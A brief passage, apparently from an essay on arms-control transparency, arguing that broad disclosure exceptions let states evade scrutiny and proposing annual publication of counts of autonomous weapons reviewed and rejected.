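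If a promise to disclose has a broad enough exception, a state can keep the promise without disclosing anything, and other states cannot tell whether it is being careful or evasive. A state could instead promise to publish each year how many autonomous weapons it has reviewed and how many it has rejected, which would reveal very little to an enemy. The numbers might be false, but everyone would at least notice if the state stopped publishing them.
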